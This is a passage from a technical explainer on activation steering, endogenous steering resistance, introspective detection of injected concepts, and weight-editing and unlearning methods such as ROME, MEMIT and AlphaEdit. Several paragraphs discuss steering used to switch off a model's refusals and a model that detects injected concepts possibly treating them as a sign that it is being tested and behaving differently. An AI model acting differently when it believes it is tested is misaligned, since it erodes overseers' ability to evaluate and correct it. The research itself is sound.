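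Siu and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first rejects any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Steering was often stronger without this filter, but entanglement often more than doubled. The second, conditional steering, applies the vector only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the prompts it is meant for. For refusal, it was as strong as unfiltered steering, with entanglement close to the filtered level. It worked badly for bias because questions about bias look too much like ordinary instructions, so the condition triggered when it shouldn't have. Even with conditional steering, reducing one kind of hallucination in Llama left the model partly jailbroken, far more biased and less accurate on moral questions.

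No method or model was consistently the safest. Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition may be the cause, but they didn't test this. An engineer has to measure the leakage for her own combination of model, method and behaviour.

### Does the effect belong to the chosen direction?

If adding a "truthfulness" vector makes a model more truthful, the vector may represent truthfulness, or many other vectors might have the same effect. Researchers usually check this by comparing the vector with random directions of the same length. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) shows that this is a weak test. It compares a CAA vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes with 960 other directions.

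Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed the next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by the same amount. They then measured how far each one shifted the model's preference towards the right answer. The CAA vector shifted it by 4.23 units. Random directions, which in a space this large are nearly perpendicular to the CAA vector, averaged 1.12, or 26.5 per cent of its effect. Directions that partly resembled the CAA vector did much better:

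| Cosine similarity to the CAA vector | Share of its effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The direction matters, since reversing it reverses the effect. But a vector with a cosine similarity of only 0.30 to it (about 73 degrees away) had almost three quarters of the effect. So if a vector outperforms random directions, that shows it is in roughly the right region of activation space, but not that it is the model's representation of truthfulness.

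Luo and colleagues also tried a stricter comparison. They took the same example pairs, reversed the sign of each difference at random and averaged the results. This is meant to randomize the labels while keeping everything else about how the vector was made. Four of 320 such vectors beat the real one, enough for the real one to fail the threshold they had set in advance. But all four had cosine similarities of at least 0.80 with the real vector. If most of the differences lie roughly along one line, averaging them with random signs still tends to produce a vector along that line, in one direction or the other. The comparison was therefore partly between the vector and near-copies of itself, so failing it is weaker evidence against the vector than it seems.

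Another part of the test measured performance on the questions where steering worked worst. The vector steered the model the wrong way on at least seven of the 128 questions, and on this measure it didn't beat any of the three groups of comparison directions. A steering vector can pass the complete test, as one that makes a model continue English text in French did in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

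The anti-flattery result also transferred badly. On 1,024 new factual claims, the same method improved the margin between right and wrong answers in only one of three models, and didn't reliably improve accuracy in any. Luo and colleagues then wrote two versions of each of 64 other questions, one in which the user states the wrong answer and one in which the user states the right one. They tested two models and scored the answers in two ways. Steering helped in all four cases when the user was wrong, but lowered the score in three of the four when the user was right. We would expect this pattern if the vector made the model disagree with the user regardless of who was right. Steering would have looked successful if the test had included only users who were wrong.

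Only Qwen passed both versions, and only when the test scored complete answer options. The result reversed when people rated the models' free-text answers. DeepSeek gave mistaken users the correct fact 17 percentage points more often and did no worse with users who were right, while Qwen's gain was under two points and not significant. The detailed comparison of directions covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The test with right and mistaken users is easy to run, though, and would suit any vector meant to make a model more truthful.

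### Models that recover while being steered

A large model sometimes counteracts the steering vector, a possibility the tests so far do not consider. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models 38 "explain how" questions while adding an unrelated SAE feature at every token of the reply. They set the strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation, raising the score from 0 to 75. The vector was active throughout, and the second attempt contained a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

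McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of steered replies and improved its answer in about half of these, a success rate of 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, were all below 1 per cent. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 replies. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they miss replies that return to the subject without one. The largest model also differs from the others in training and, in most cases, architecture, so size may not explain its higher rate.

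To look for a mechanism, the researchers compared the 70-billion-parameter model's activations on matching questions and answers with those on shuffled ones, and found 26 SAE features whose activity differed. Setting these features to zero during steering cut the rate of successful correction from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. Doing the same to random features of similar activity gave a rate of 4.2 per cent, a change within the margin of error. The 26 features therefore contribute to the behaviour, but most of it remains without them. About half were more active when the answer was off topic and half were less active, so together they aren't a simple detector of off-topic answers.

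A control experiment suggests that a model can restart an off-topic reply just from reading the visible text, without detecting the interference inside itself. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic beginnings of steered replies and gave them to the same model, without steering, as if it had written them itself. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model in the matched comparison, and about 95 per cent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half. Steering therefore makes restarts rarer and less successful.

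After correcting itself, the model stays on topic even though the steering vector is still active, partly because a model that has just written relevant sentences tends to write more of them. In a test on 447 episodes of self-correction, steered text with no helpful beginning scored 8.7 for relevance. Steered text scored 30.4 after an on-topic beginning of matching length, and the model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. On-topic context thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from an internal mechanism, or from the correction being unusually helpful context. The comparison may also exaggerate the difference, because the paper counts an episode as resistance only if the correction improved the answer. The natural corrections were therefore probably selected for success, while the other texts weren't.

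Prompts can make resistance to steering much more common. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, successful corrections rose from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. After fine-tuning on examples of self-correction, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model also restarted its answers more often, but each restart was no more likely to succeed than before.

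### Can models detect an injected concept?

Other experiments test more directly for internal detection by asking about the intervention before the concept appears in the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude Opus 4.1 that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it noticed one. Some trials included an injected concept vector, and control trials did not. The model sometimes identified the injection and named the concept, such as "all caps". It did so before its own text could have revealed the injection, so the detection must have used its activations. Other models did this less often. Lindsey warns that the rest of what a model says about the experience may be made up. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test and tells the model that half of the trials are controls, which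 guards against a model that simply says yes.

A model's denial that it was steered isn't good evidence that it detected nothing. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied any injection by default, but when they translated its intermediate activations into word predictions, they found clear signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. It was less good at identifying which of nine concepts they had injected, and its answers carried 1.05 of the roughly 3.2 bits of information needed for perfect identification.

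Resistance to steering could help or harm safety. Someone with access to a model's activations could use steering to switch off its refusals, and a model that returned to its normal behaviour would be harder to misuse. But developers also steer models to test them or make them more honest, and the same resistance would weaken those interventions. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model has no way to tell a helpful vector from a hostile one. A model that notices an injected concept could also take it as a sign that it is being tested and behave differently. The resistance experiments used harmless distractions such as body positions, and McKenzie and colleagues list steering towards harmful content, honesty and evaluation awareness as open questions. The 3.8 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often a model would resist a vector that matters for safety.

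## How is a single fact rewritten in a language model's weights?

A steering vector works only while code adds it to the activations. To change a fact permanently, an engineer edits the weights. Suppose she wants GPT-2 XL to state that the Space Needle is in Paris. Researchers often test editing methods with false facts like this one, because a model that gives the new answer is unlikely to have learned it in training.

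### What an edit has to do

Producing "Paris" after one particular sentence is not enough. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, define four criteria, each measured as the share of test prompts that the edited model gets right:

| Criterion | Example prompt | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | The Space Needle is in the city of | Paris |
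| Generalisation | Where would a tourist find the Space Needle? | Paris |
| Locality | Pike Place Market is in the city of | Whatever the model answered before |
| Portability | The Space Needle is in the country of | France |

Papers differ on what counts as success. Meng and colleagues tested their editing method on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts they built for the purpose. They count an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one. An edit that leaves the new answer, "Paris", at 2 per cent and the old answer, "Seattle", at 1 per cent would pass, although the model would rarely write either. The locality prompts ask about subjects that share the old answer, such as other places in Seattle, because an edit is most likely to affect similar subjects by mistake. Meng and colleagues also check fluency, since some edited models repeat words, as in "medicine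 medicine medicine".

Locality is harder to measure than it sounds. It compares the edited model's answers with the original model's, so an unedited model should score 100 per cent. In Ren and colleagues' results for one 8-billion-parameter model, the unedited model scores 15.5, evidently because their test compares its answers with a reference answer instead. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found that only 33 per cent of the reference answers in ZsRE, a widely used set of questions, agreed in meaning with Llama-3-8B's answers before any editing. Even when the meaning agreed, the exact wording matched only 0.5 per cent of the time.

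Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's next-token probabilities before and after the edit. One measure is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Another is the overlap between the most likely tokens before and after the edit. The top-1 overlap, for example, is how often the most likely token stays the same.

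### An MLP layer as a memory

Meng and colleagues published their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), together with causal tracing. ROME treats an MLP layer as an associative memory, a store that returns a value when given a key. The key, k, consists of the MLP's neuron activations at a token and identifies the subject. The MLP's second matrix, W, turns k into the value Wk, which represents the information the layer retrieves about that subject. These keys and values are separate from the ones in attention.

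One matrix can store many pairs. If the keys all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, then

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

returns exactly v₁ when multiplied by k₁, because every other term vanishes. When the keys overlap, the memory returns mixtures, and the best W is the one with the smallest total squared error. Geva and colleagues had already described MLP layers as key-value memories in 2021, but with a separate entry for each neuron. ROME uses the whole list of neuron activations as one key.

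To find the key for the Space Needle, the engineer runs the model on 20 short texts that end with that name, each with a different random opening. She then averages k at the last token of the name across these texts. The model processes text from left to right, so this key cannot depend on whether the words that follow concern the tower's city, its height or its architect.

The key also explains why edits work in only one direction. The prompt "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" doesn't contain the name, so it produces different keys, and changing its completion takes a second edit.

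The memory view is an assumption that some researchers dispute. He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, cite a rival hypothesis in which attention and MLP layers share the storage of facts, and each neuron contributes to many facts. ROME's derivation doesn't require the memory view to be completely true, but it does assume that changing one key's value at one layer is enough to change the model's answer.

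### The smallest change that stores a fact

Let v be the value that makes the model answer "Paris", and let the new matrix be W′ = W + Δ. The edit has to map k to v, so Δ must satisfy

Δk = r, where r = v − Wk

The vector r is the residual, the difference between the new value and the old one. Infinitely many matrices satisfy this condition. ROME picks the one that disturbs the existing keys k₁, k₂, … the least:

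minimise Σ ‖Δkⱼ‖² subject to Δk = r

This sum depends on the old keys only through the matrix C = Σ kⱼkⱼᵀ, their uncentred covariance. Nobody has a list of the keys a model stores, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys that the layer computed from Wikipedia text.

The standard way to minimise something under a constraint is to introduce a vector of multipliers, Λ, and set the derivative to zero. This gives ΔC = Λkᵀ, so Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Substituting this into Δk = r gives Λ = r / (kᵀC⁻¹k), and the complete update is

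W′ = W + r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The effect on any other key x follows directly:

W′x = Wx + s(x) r, where s(x) = kᵀC⁻¹x / kᵀC⁻¹k

A ROME edit therefore behaves like a steering vector r that the layer adds automatically, with a strength s(x) that depends on the key. The strength is 1 for the Space Needle's key k, and 0 for a key perpendicular to k after weighting by C⁻¹. Keys similar to k usually have a strength between 0 and 1.

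### The update on two numbers

Suppose each key and value is a pair of numbers, and W and C are both the identity matrix. The memory then returns every key unchanged, and ordinary keys are spread evenly in all directions. The edit should map k = (1, 1) to v = (2, 0).

The old value is Wk = (1, 1), so r = (2, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1). With C as the identity, kᵀC⁻¹k is 1 + 1 = 2, and the change is rkᵀ/2, which has the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). Adding it to W gives a matrix with the rows

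(1.5, 0.5)

(−0.5, 0.5)

This maps (1, 1) to (2, 0), as required. It doesn't change the value for (1, −1), because that key is perpendicular to k. But the neighbouring key (1, 0) has s = ½, so its value moves from (1, 0) to (1.5, −0.5). If (1, 0) were the key of another Seattle landmark, the edit would have changed that landmark's value half as much as it changed the Space Needle's.

In ROME, the covariance can reduce this damage for common keys by shifting it to rare ones. Suppose keys along (1, 0) are common in ordinary text, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal instead of 1 and 1. The same formula then gives the rows (1.2, 0.8) and (−0.2, 0.2). The output for (1, 0) moves only to (1.2, −0.2), but the output for the rarer key (0, 1) moves further than before.

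### Protecting keys completely

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, turn this preference into a hard rule. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys to protect. They multiply the change by a projection matrix P, chosen so that PK₀ = 0. Then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

whatever Δ is, so the protected keys keep their values exactly. P keeps only the directions that no protected key uses, which form the null space of K₀.

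To protect (1, 0) in the example, P has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). It turns the edited key (1, 1) into Pk = (0, 1). The smallest change that still maps k to v is r(Pk)ᵀ / (kᵀPk), with the rows (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the new matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). ROME would approach the same matrix if C gave (1, 0) more and more weight. The three edits compare as follows:

| Key | Original value | ROME, even keys | ROME, (1, 0) common | Null space, (1, 0) protected |
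|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), edited | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.2, −0.2) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.2) | (1, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0.4, −0.4) | (0, 0) |
| Size of the change | – | 1 | 1.17 | 1.41 |

Protecting (1, 0) makes the change larger and shifts it to other keys. The key (1, −1), which the first ROME edit left alone, now returns zero. The key (0, 1) now returns the same value as (1, 0), so later layers can't distinguish these two keys from this layer's output.

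AlphaEdit's actual formula also penalises the size of the change, which makes the calculation stable. For a single edit with these numbers, the penalty leaves k at (1.5, 0.5), halfway to its target. The penalty has less effect when Pk is longer. For a series of edits, Fang and colleagues add another term that penalises changes to the keys of earlier edits.

The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in the equation. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia, and these keys rarely leave a direction completely unused. They therefore treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the keys use it, is at most 0.01. As a result, protected values may change slightly, and the guarantee doesn't cover keys unlike those in the sample. The amount that can be protected is also limited. If the example protected both (1, 0) and (0, 1), P would be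 zero and no edit would be possible.

### Finding the new value

All these formulas need v, and nobody can write down by hand the vector that means "in Paris". ROME finds it by gradient descent while the weights stay fixed. The engineer replaces the MLP's output at the last token of "Space Needle" with a trial vector z, lets the remaining layers run, and computes a loss with two parts:

loss(z) = −log P(Paris | prompt, z) + λ · KL(predictions with z, original predictions)

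The first part of the loss falls as "Paris" becomes more likely. Meng and colleagues average it over several random openings so that z doesn't depend on one context. The second part uses the prompt "The Space Needle is a" and penalises any change in how the model continues it. This penalty is necessary because every sentence about the Space Needle uses the same key, so the new value has to carry the information that it is a tower as well as that it is in Paris. Each step changes z a little to lower the loss. After at most 20 steps, the engineer takes z as v and uses the formula to change the weights. The whole edit takes about two seconds on GPT-2 XL.

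Even with the second part of the loss, an edit can still change what the model treats the subject as being. After an edit to make GPT-2 XL name Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model wrote that Microsoft had used Sonic Drift 2 for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. The output reflected the new developer but no longer described the product as a game.

The search also favors any vector that produces the new word, regardless of how it does so. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, compare the search to an adversarial attack, which looks for the smallest change that forces a chosen output. They suspect the search often finds a shortcut from the subject to the new word, and report that edited models also give the new answer when the prompt says "is not".

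### Many facts and several layers

ROME stores one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts at once with a method called MEMIT. It stacks the new keys as the columns of a matrix K₁ and the residuals as the columns of R, then computes

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys, multiplied by a weight λ. A typical λ is 15,000, which weights these keys as if there were 15,000 of them to preserve.

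According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME treats the new fact as a constraint that must be met exactly, whereas MEMIT only includes the fact's error in the total it minimises. In the example above, with C₀ as the identity, MEMIT maps k to (1.67, 0.33), two thirds of the way to (2, 0). A larger λ would leave the result further from (2, 0).

Partly for this reason, MEMIT divides the work among several layers, for instance layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. It proceeds as follows:

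1. For each fact, gradient descent finds a target for the residual stream at the last of these layers. The settings for GPT-J in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) allow up to 25 steps and limit the change to 0.75 times the length of the original activation.
2. At layer 3, the formula makes a weight change that aims to cover one sixth of the distance to the target, for all facts together.
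3. The engineer runs the edited model again, because changing layer 3 has changed the activations in the layers above it.
4. Layer 4 aims for one fifth of the distance that remains, layer 5 for a quarter, and so on. Layer 8 aims for all of what is left.

With these settings, 10,000 edits to GPT-J take about nine hours.

The layers between 3 and 8 transform a change made at layer 3, although the division into equal shares assumes that the change reaches layer 8 pointing in the same direction. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, measured this effect in Llama-3-8B, where MEMIT edits layers 4 to 8. A change made at layer 4 had a cosine similarity of 0.34 with the resulting change at layer 8, or an angle of about 70 degrees.

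Their alternative, forward replay, finds the target at the first edited layer instead of the last. The engineer puts that target into the model, runs it forward, and records the activations at the later layers as their targets. These targets fit together because they all come from one run of the model, and the extra run through four layers costs almost nothing. The table gives the share of the original distance to the target that remained after each layer's edit, averaged over 2,000 CounterFact edits:

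| | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, if they worked | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 96% | 91% | 83% | 69% | 36% |
| Forward replay | 37% | 15% | 8% | 5% | 3% |

The wrong direction can't explain all of MEMIT's shortfall. At layer 8, there are no layers in between to change the edit's direction, but the edit still covered only about half of the remaining distance. The rest of the shortfall presumably comes from the weight the formula gives to preserving old keys.

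Forward replay raised the share of reworded questions that the model answered correctly from 48 to 61 per cent, so even with a nearly perfect match to the target, the model still answered almost four in ten incorrectly. Forward replay also concentrates most of the editing in the earliest layer, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Choosing a target that takes up less room

Many different vectors make "Paris" likely, so an engineer can choose one that interferes less with other edits. Sparse Target Optimization, a method from 2026, does this. For two edits a and b, each computed alone, the weight changes are Δₐ = rₐuₐᵀ and Δ_b = r_b u_bᵀ, where u is a vector that depends only on the keys. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, measure the overlap between the changes by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products:

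overlap = (rₐ · r_b)(uₐ · u_b)

If the residuals are perpendicular, the overlap is zero, no matter how similar the two subjects are. A large positive overlap means the edits reinforce each other and disturb other knowledge more, and a large negative one means they partly cancel.

A computer can't hold thousands of these searches in memory at once to compare their residuals. Chen and colleagues therefore add a penalty to each search separately:

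new loss = MEMIT's loss + λ₁ Σ |rᵢ|

The same type of penalty keeps most features of a sparse autoencoder at zero. MEMIT's loss already contains a squared penalty, which shrinks large entries the most. The new penalty mainly removes small entries and leaves the large ones almost unchanged. Two residuals with few large entries are less likely to overlap, though they still can if the same entries matter for both facts.

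In Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty cut the average size of rₐ · r_b from 541 to 251, while the loss for predicting the new answer rose only from 0.0152 to 0.0161. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, the model's most likely next token on unrelated prompts was unchanged in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 42 per cent for MEMIT. Edit success, measured by exact answers, also rose from 92.3 to 99.9 per cent.

The improvement has limits. With 10,000 edits, success was 59 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for MEMIT, but the most likely token stayed the same on only 20 per cent of unrelated prompts. On GPT-J with ZsRE questions, success fell from 96.6 to 89.1 per cent. The penalty also needs tuning, since tripling it in GPT-2 XL made behaviour on other prompts more stable but reduced correct answers to reworded questions from 60 to 46 per cent. Chen and colleagues did not include forward replay in their comparison,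 so it isn't clear which of the two improves the target more.

### Other ways to update a fact

Plain fine-tuning is the simplest alternative. Like ROME's search for v, it uses gradient descent to raise the probability of "Paris", but it updates the model's weights at each step rather than a single activation. This objective does not protect other facts. A constrained version keeps each weight within a small distance of its original value, which Meng and colleagues set to 0.0005 for GPT-2 XL. A tight limit protects other facts, but the model can end up giving the new answer for only one wording of the prompt.

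MEND trains a second network, a hypernetwork, to do the editing. The engineer first computes the gradient for the new fact, as in fine-tuning. MEND then converts it into a weight change that is meant to generalise better and do less damage. The gradient of a weight matrix at one token is the product of two vectors, so the hypernetwork can process those two vectors instead of millions of numbers. An edit takes about a tenth of a second, but training the hypernetwork takes hours or days, and each hypernetwork fits only one model. It may also work less well over a long series of edits, since every edit moves the model further from the one it was trained to edit.

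Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and store edits in a separate memory. SERAC trains a classifier to detect whether a stored edit applies to a question. If one does, a second model answers; otherwise, the original model does. GRACE stores edits in a codebook and uses them to change the model's activations while it runs. It protects unrelated answers well, but He and colleagues describe it as relying on rote memorisation. In Ren and colleagues' tests on a reasoning model, GRACE gave the new answer to 38 per cent of the edited questions but only 3 per cent of reworded ones, no more than the unedited model.

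An engineer can also store the new fact as text and put it in the prompt when a question calls for it. Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which He and colleagues propose, works in three steps:

1. A search program finds the stored texts closest to the user's question.
2. The language model judges whether they are relevant to it.
3. If they are, the model receives the texts along with the question. If not, it receives the question alone.

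SCR needs no training and no access to the weights. The model can combine the stored fact with what it has already learned and infer, for example, that a tower in Paris is in France. On the same reasoning model, after a series of edits, SCR scored 90 per cent for edit success and 45 per cent for portability, while AlphaEdit scored 46 and 8 per cent. The three people who developed SCR also worked on that comparison, but the gap is wide.

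The main drawback of retrieval is that it slows every answer, whereas an edit to the weights takes longer to make but adds no delay afterwards. Several weight-editing researchers, including Chen and colleagues, don't count retrieval as editing. The distinction hardly matters to the customer when a fact has merely gone out of date, such as the name of the shop's director. But it matters a great deal when the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge, because retrieval leaves the old information in the weights, and anyone who runs the model without retrieval can recover it.

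## Does knowing where a fact is stored tell you where to edit it?

Locate-then-edit methods are based on the assumption that the best layer to edit is the one that stores the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption in 2023 with causal tracing, which restores clean activations in a corrupted run to find the ones that carry a fact. They found that tracing gives almost no guidance about which layer to edit.

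### The test

The 652 facts came from CounterFact, and GPT-J completed all of them correctly before any editing. Hase and colleagues traced each fact and took the strongest effect at each layer. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers, from layer 1 to layer 28, the last. They measured edit success as a share of the possible improvement:

score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

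Here P is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.5.

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit at that layer, contrary to the assumption. The correlation was −0.13, and it was near zero at most other layers. When Hase and colleagues used regression to predict the editing score, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

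The 94.7 per cent may show little more than that the last layer is a bad place to edit. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every other tested layer, so there was little variance for tracing to explain. The paper's error figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.32, which is what eight layers would give if seven scored 0.98 and the last scored 0.02. Editing the last layer probably fails because ROME changes an MLP output at the subject's last token, and no attention layer remains to carry the change to the end of the prompt.

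Other measures and methods leave more room for tracing to help, and it still adds little:

| Method and measure | Variance explained by layer | With tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, edited prompt | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, edited prompt | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| MEMIT, edited prompt | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| ROME, reworded prompts | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| MEMIT, reworded prompts | 24.6% | 26.9% |
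| ROME, prompts about similar subjects | 1.1% | 1.5% |

The gains on reworded prompts are statistically significant but too small to be useful. The results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for ZsRE questions, and for a localisation method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. They were also similar for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so the results can't be explained just by facts being spread across every layer.

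Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. In the closest version, they added noise to the subject, as tracing does, and edited the weights to restore the true answer. Even then, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance. When the task was to erase a fact, which seems more likely to depend on where the fact is stored, tracing added 0.3 points or less on the edited prompt.

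### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Restoring an activation shows where information about the Space Needle passes through the unedited model, but an edit only has to make "Paris" the model's most likely next word. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an engineer can leave the layers that contribute "Seattle" as they are and add a stronger contribution towards "Paris" in another layer. Hase and colleagues hypothesize: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

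They did not test this hypothesis, and they noted one difficulty with it. Layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier layers, so where information enters the stream ought to matter. ROME's search for the new value may avoid this problem, because it takes all the later layers into account and can find a vector that works at whichever layer the engineer picked.

Tracing did help show which token to edit. Averaged over many facts, it identified the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. But it failed to show which layer to edit for a particular fact. This evidence is limited to short factual prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters.

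An edit that only overrides a fact may leave the original information in the model, as retrieval does. Edit success doesn't measure whether that information remains, so localisation might still help make a removal last.

### Finding the lookup instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that tracing finds the wrong part of the mechanism. They say that some MLP layers look up information about a subject and add it to the residual stream, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Methods that measure only the effect on the output tend to select the extraction components. After these are changed, the model can still use the fact to answer a different kind of question.

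They tested this on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict the sport from each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those layers to give a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of weights in components chosen by causal tracing or at random. They also fine-tuned the whole model.

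Edits guided by causal tracing did no better than edits made without localisation, in line with the earlier result. Edits to the lookup layers did much better on multiple-choice questions, a format that the training hadn't used. Models edited there gave the new sport with an accuracy more than 40 per cent above that for any other choice of components. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers.

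This is the best evidence that localisation can improve editing in an ordinary model, but the relearning result comes from one task with three possible sports. On the other tasks, relearning was too easy or too hard under every method to show a difference between them. When the edit changed every basketball player's sport to golf, most choices of which components to edit worked about equally well. On CounterFact, where Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers by tracing paths between components, editing those layers again gave the best results on multiple-choice questions.

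### Planting knowledge in known weights

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so researchers can't check a localisation method directly. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people and restricted where those details could be stored. They divided the people into six groups, and text about each group could update only that group's own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights. They then applied three existing unlearning methods, including AlphaEdit, to make the models forget three groups and remember the others.

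Boglioni and colleagues score precision as the probability that a weight holding the targeted knowledge shows more sign of the method's changes than a weight that doesn't, so chance is 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a simple gradient method that was given the right weights scored 0.915. The gradient method was also slightly better at making the model forget the targeted knowledge, and it preserved more of the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Models edited with it leaked the fewest addresses when the researchers trained them further on other people's details and prompted them 200 times about each forgotten person. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the best existing method resisted this attack equally well.

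The poor precision of existing methods is partly a result of the experiment's design. The planted weights are scattered at random, so every large matrix contains about the same share of them, and a method that selects whole layers or matrices can't do much better than chance. The success of the informed method is more useful evidence, because it shows that knowing the correct location helps. But the experiment put the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep in separate weights, which ordinary training doesn't do.

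In ordinary models, there may be no single correct set of weights to edit. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* and concluded that effective unlearning doesn't require changing one particular set of weights. This fits the idea that edits in many different places can override a fact.

Localisation is more clearly useful for deletion than for editing. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identifies vectors in the weights of two open models that encode hundreds of concepts. Common unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors, but deleting the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made adversarial prompts less effective. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing particular attention heads removes particular capabilities. This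 result is less surprising because the method finds the heads by measuring the damage from removing them.

### Locations that move during training

A location that is correct before training can also be out of date afterwards. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied circuits, the smallest sets of components and connections that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its general knowledge. In one run they trained only 800 components from the arithmetic circuit, and in another only 800 random components. Both runs did better than training the whole model, but there was no substantial difference between them, so the benefit seems to have come from training fewer weights.

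The circuits changed during fine-tuning, especially in the attention layers, so freezing everything outside the original circuit also froze components the model would have come to use. MLP layers changed less, which may explain why localisation looks better for facts than for skills. When Chen and colleagues made a model unlearn hazardous biology, it got 73.6 per cent of the questions wrong after training on the circuit and 71.6 per cent after training on random components. For the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, the figures were 95.5 and 95.2 per cent.

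Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole model first, found the circuit in the fine-tuned model, and then went back to the original model and trained only that circuit's components. This gave clear gains on arithmetic and on the general questions. The method isn't practical yet, because it requires fine-tuning the whole model to find out which components to train. *The Anatomy of an Edit* also looks for locations after the change, by comparing successful edits with failed ones. Across several editing methods, attention in the middle and late layers did the most to promote the new answer, although these methods usually edit MLPs.

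### The right location with the wrong value

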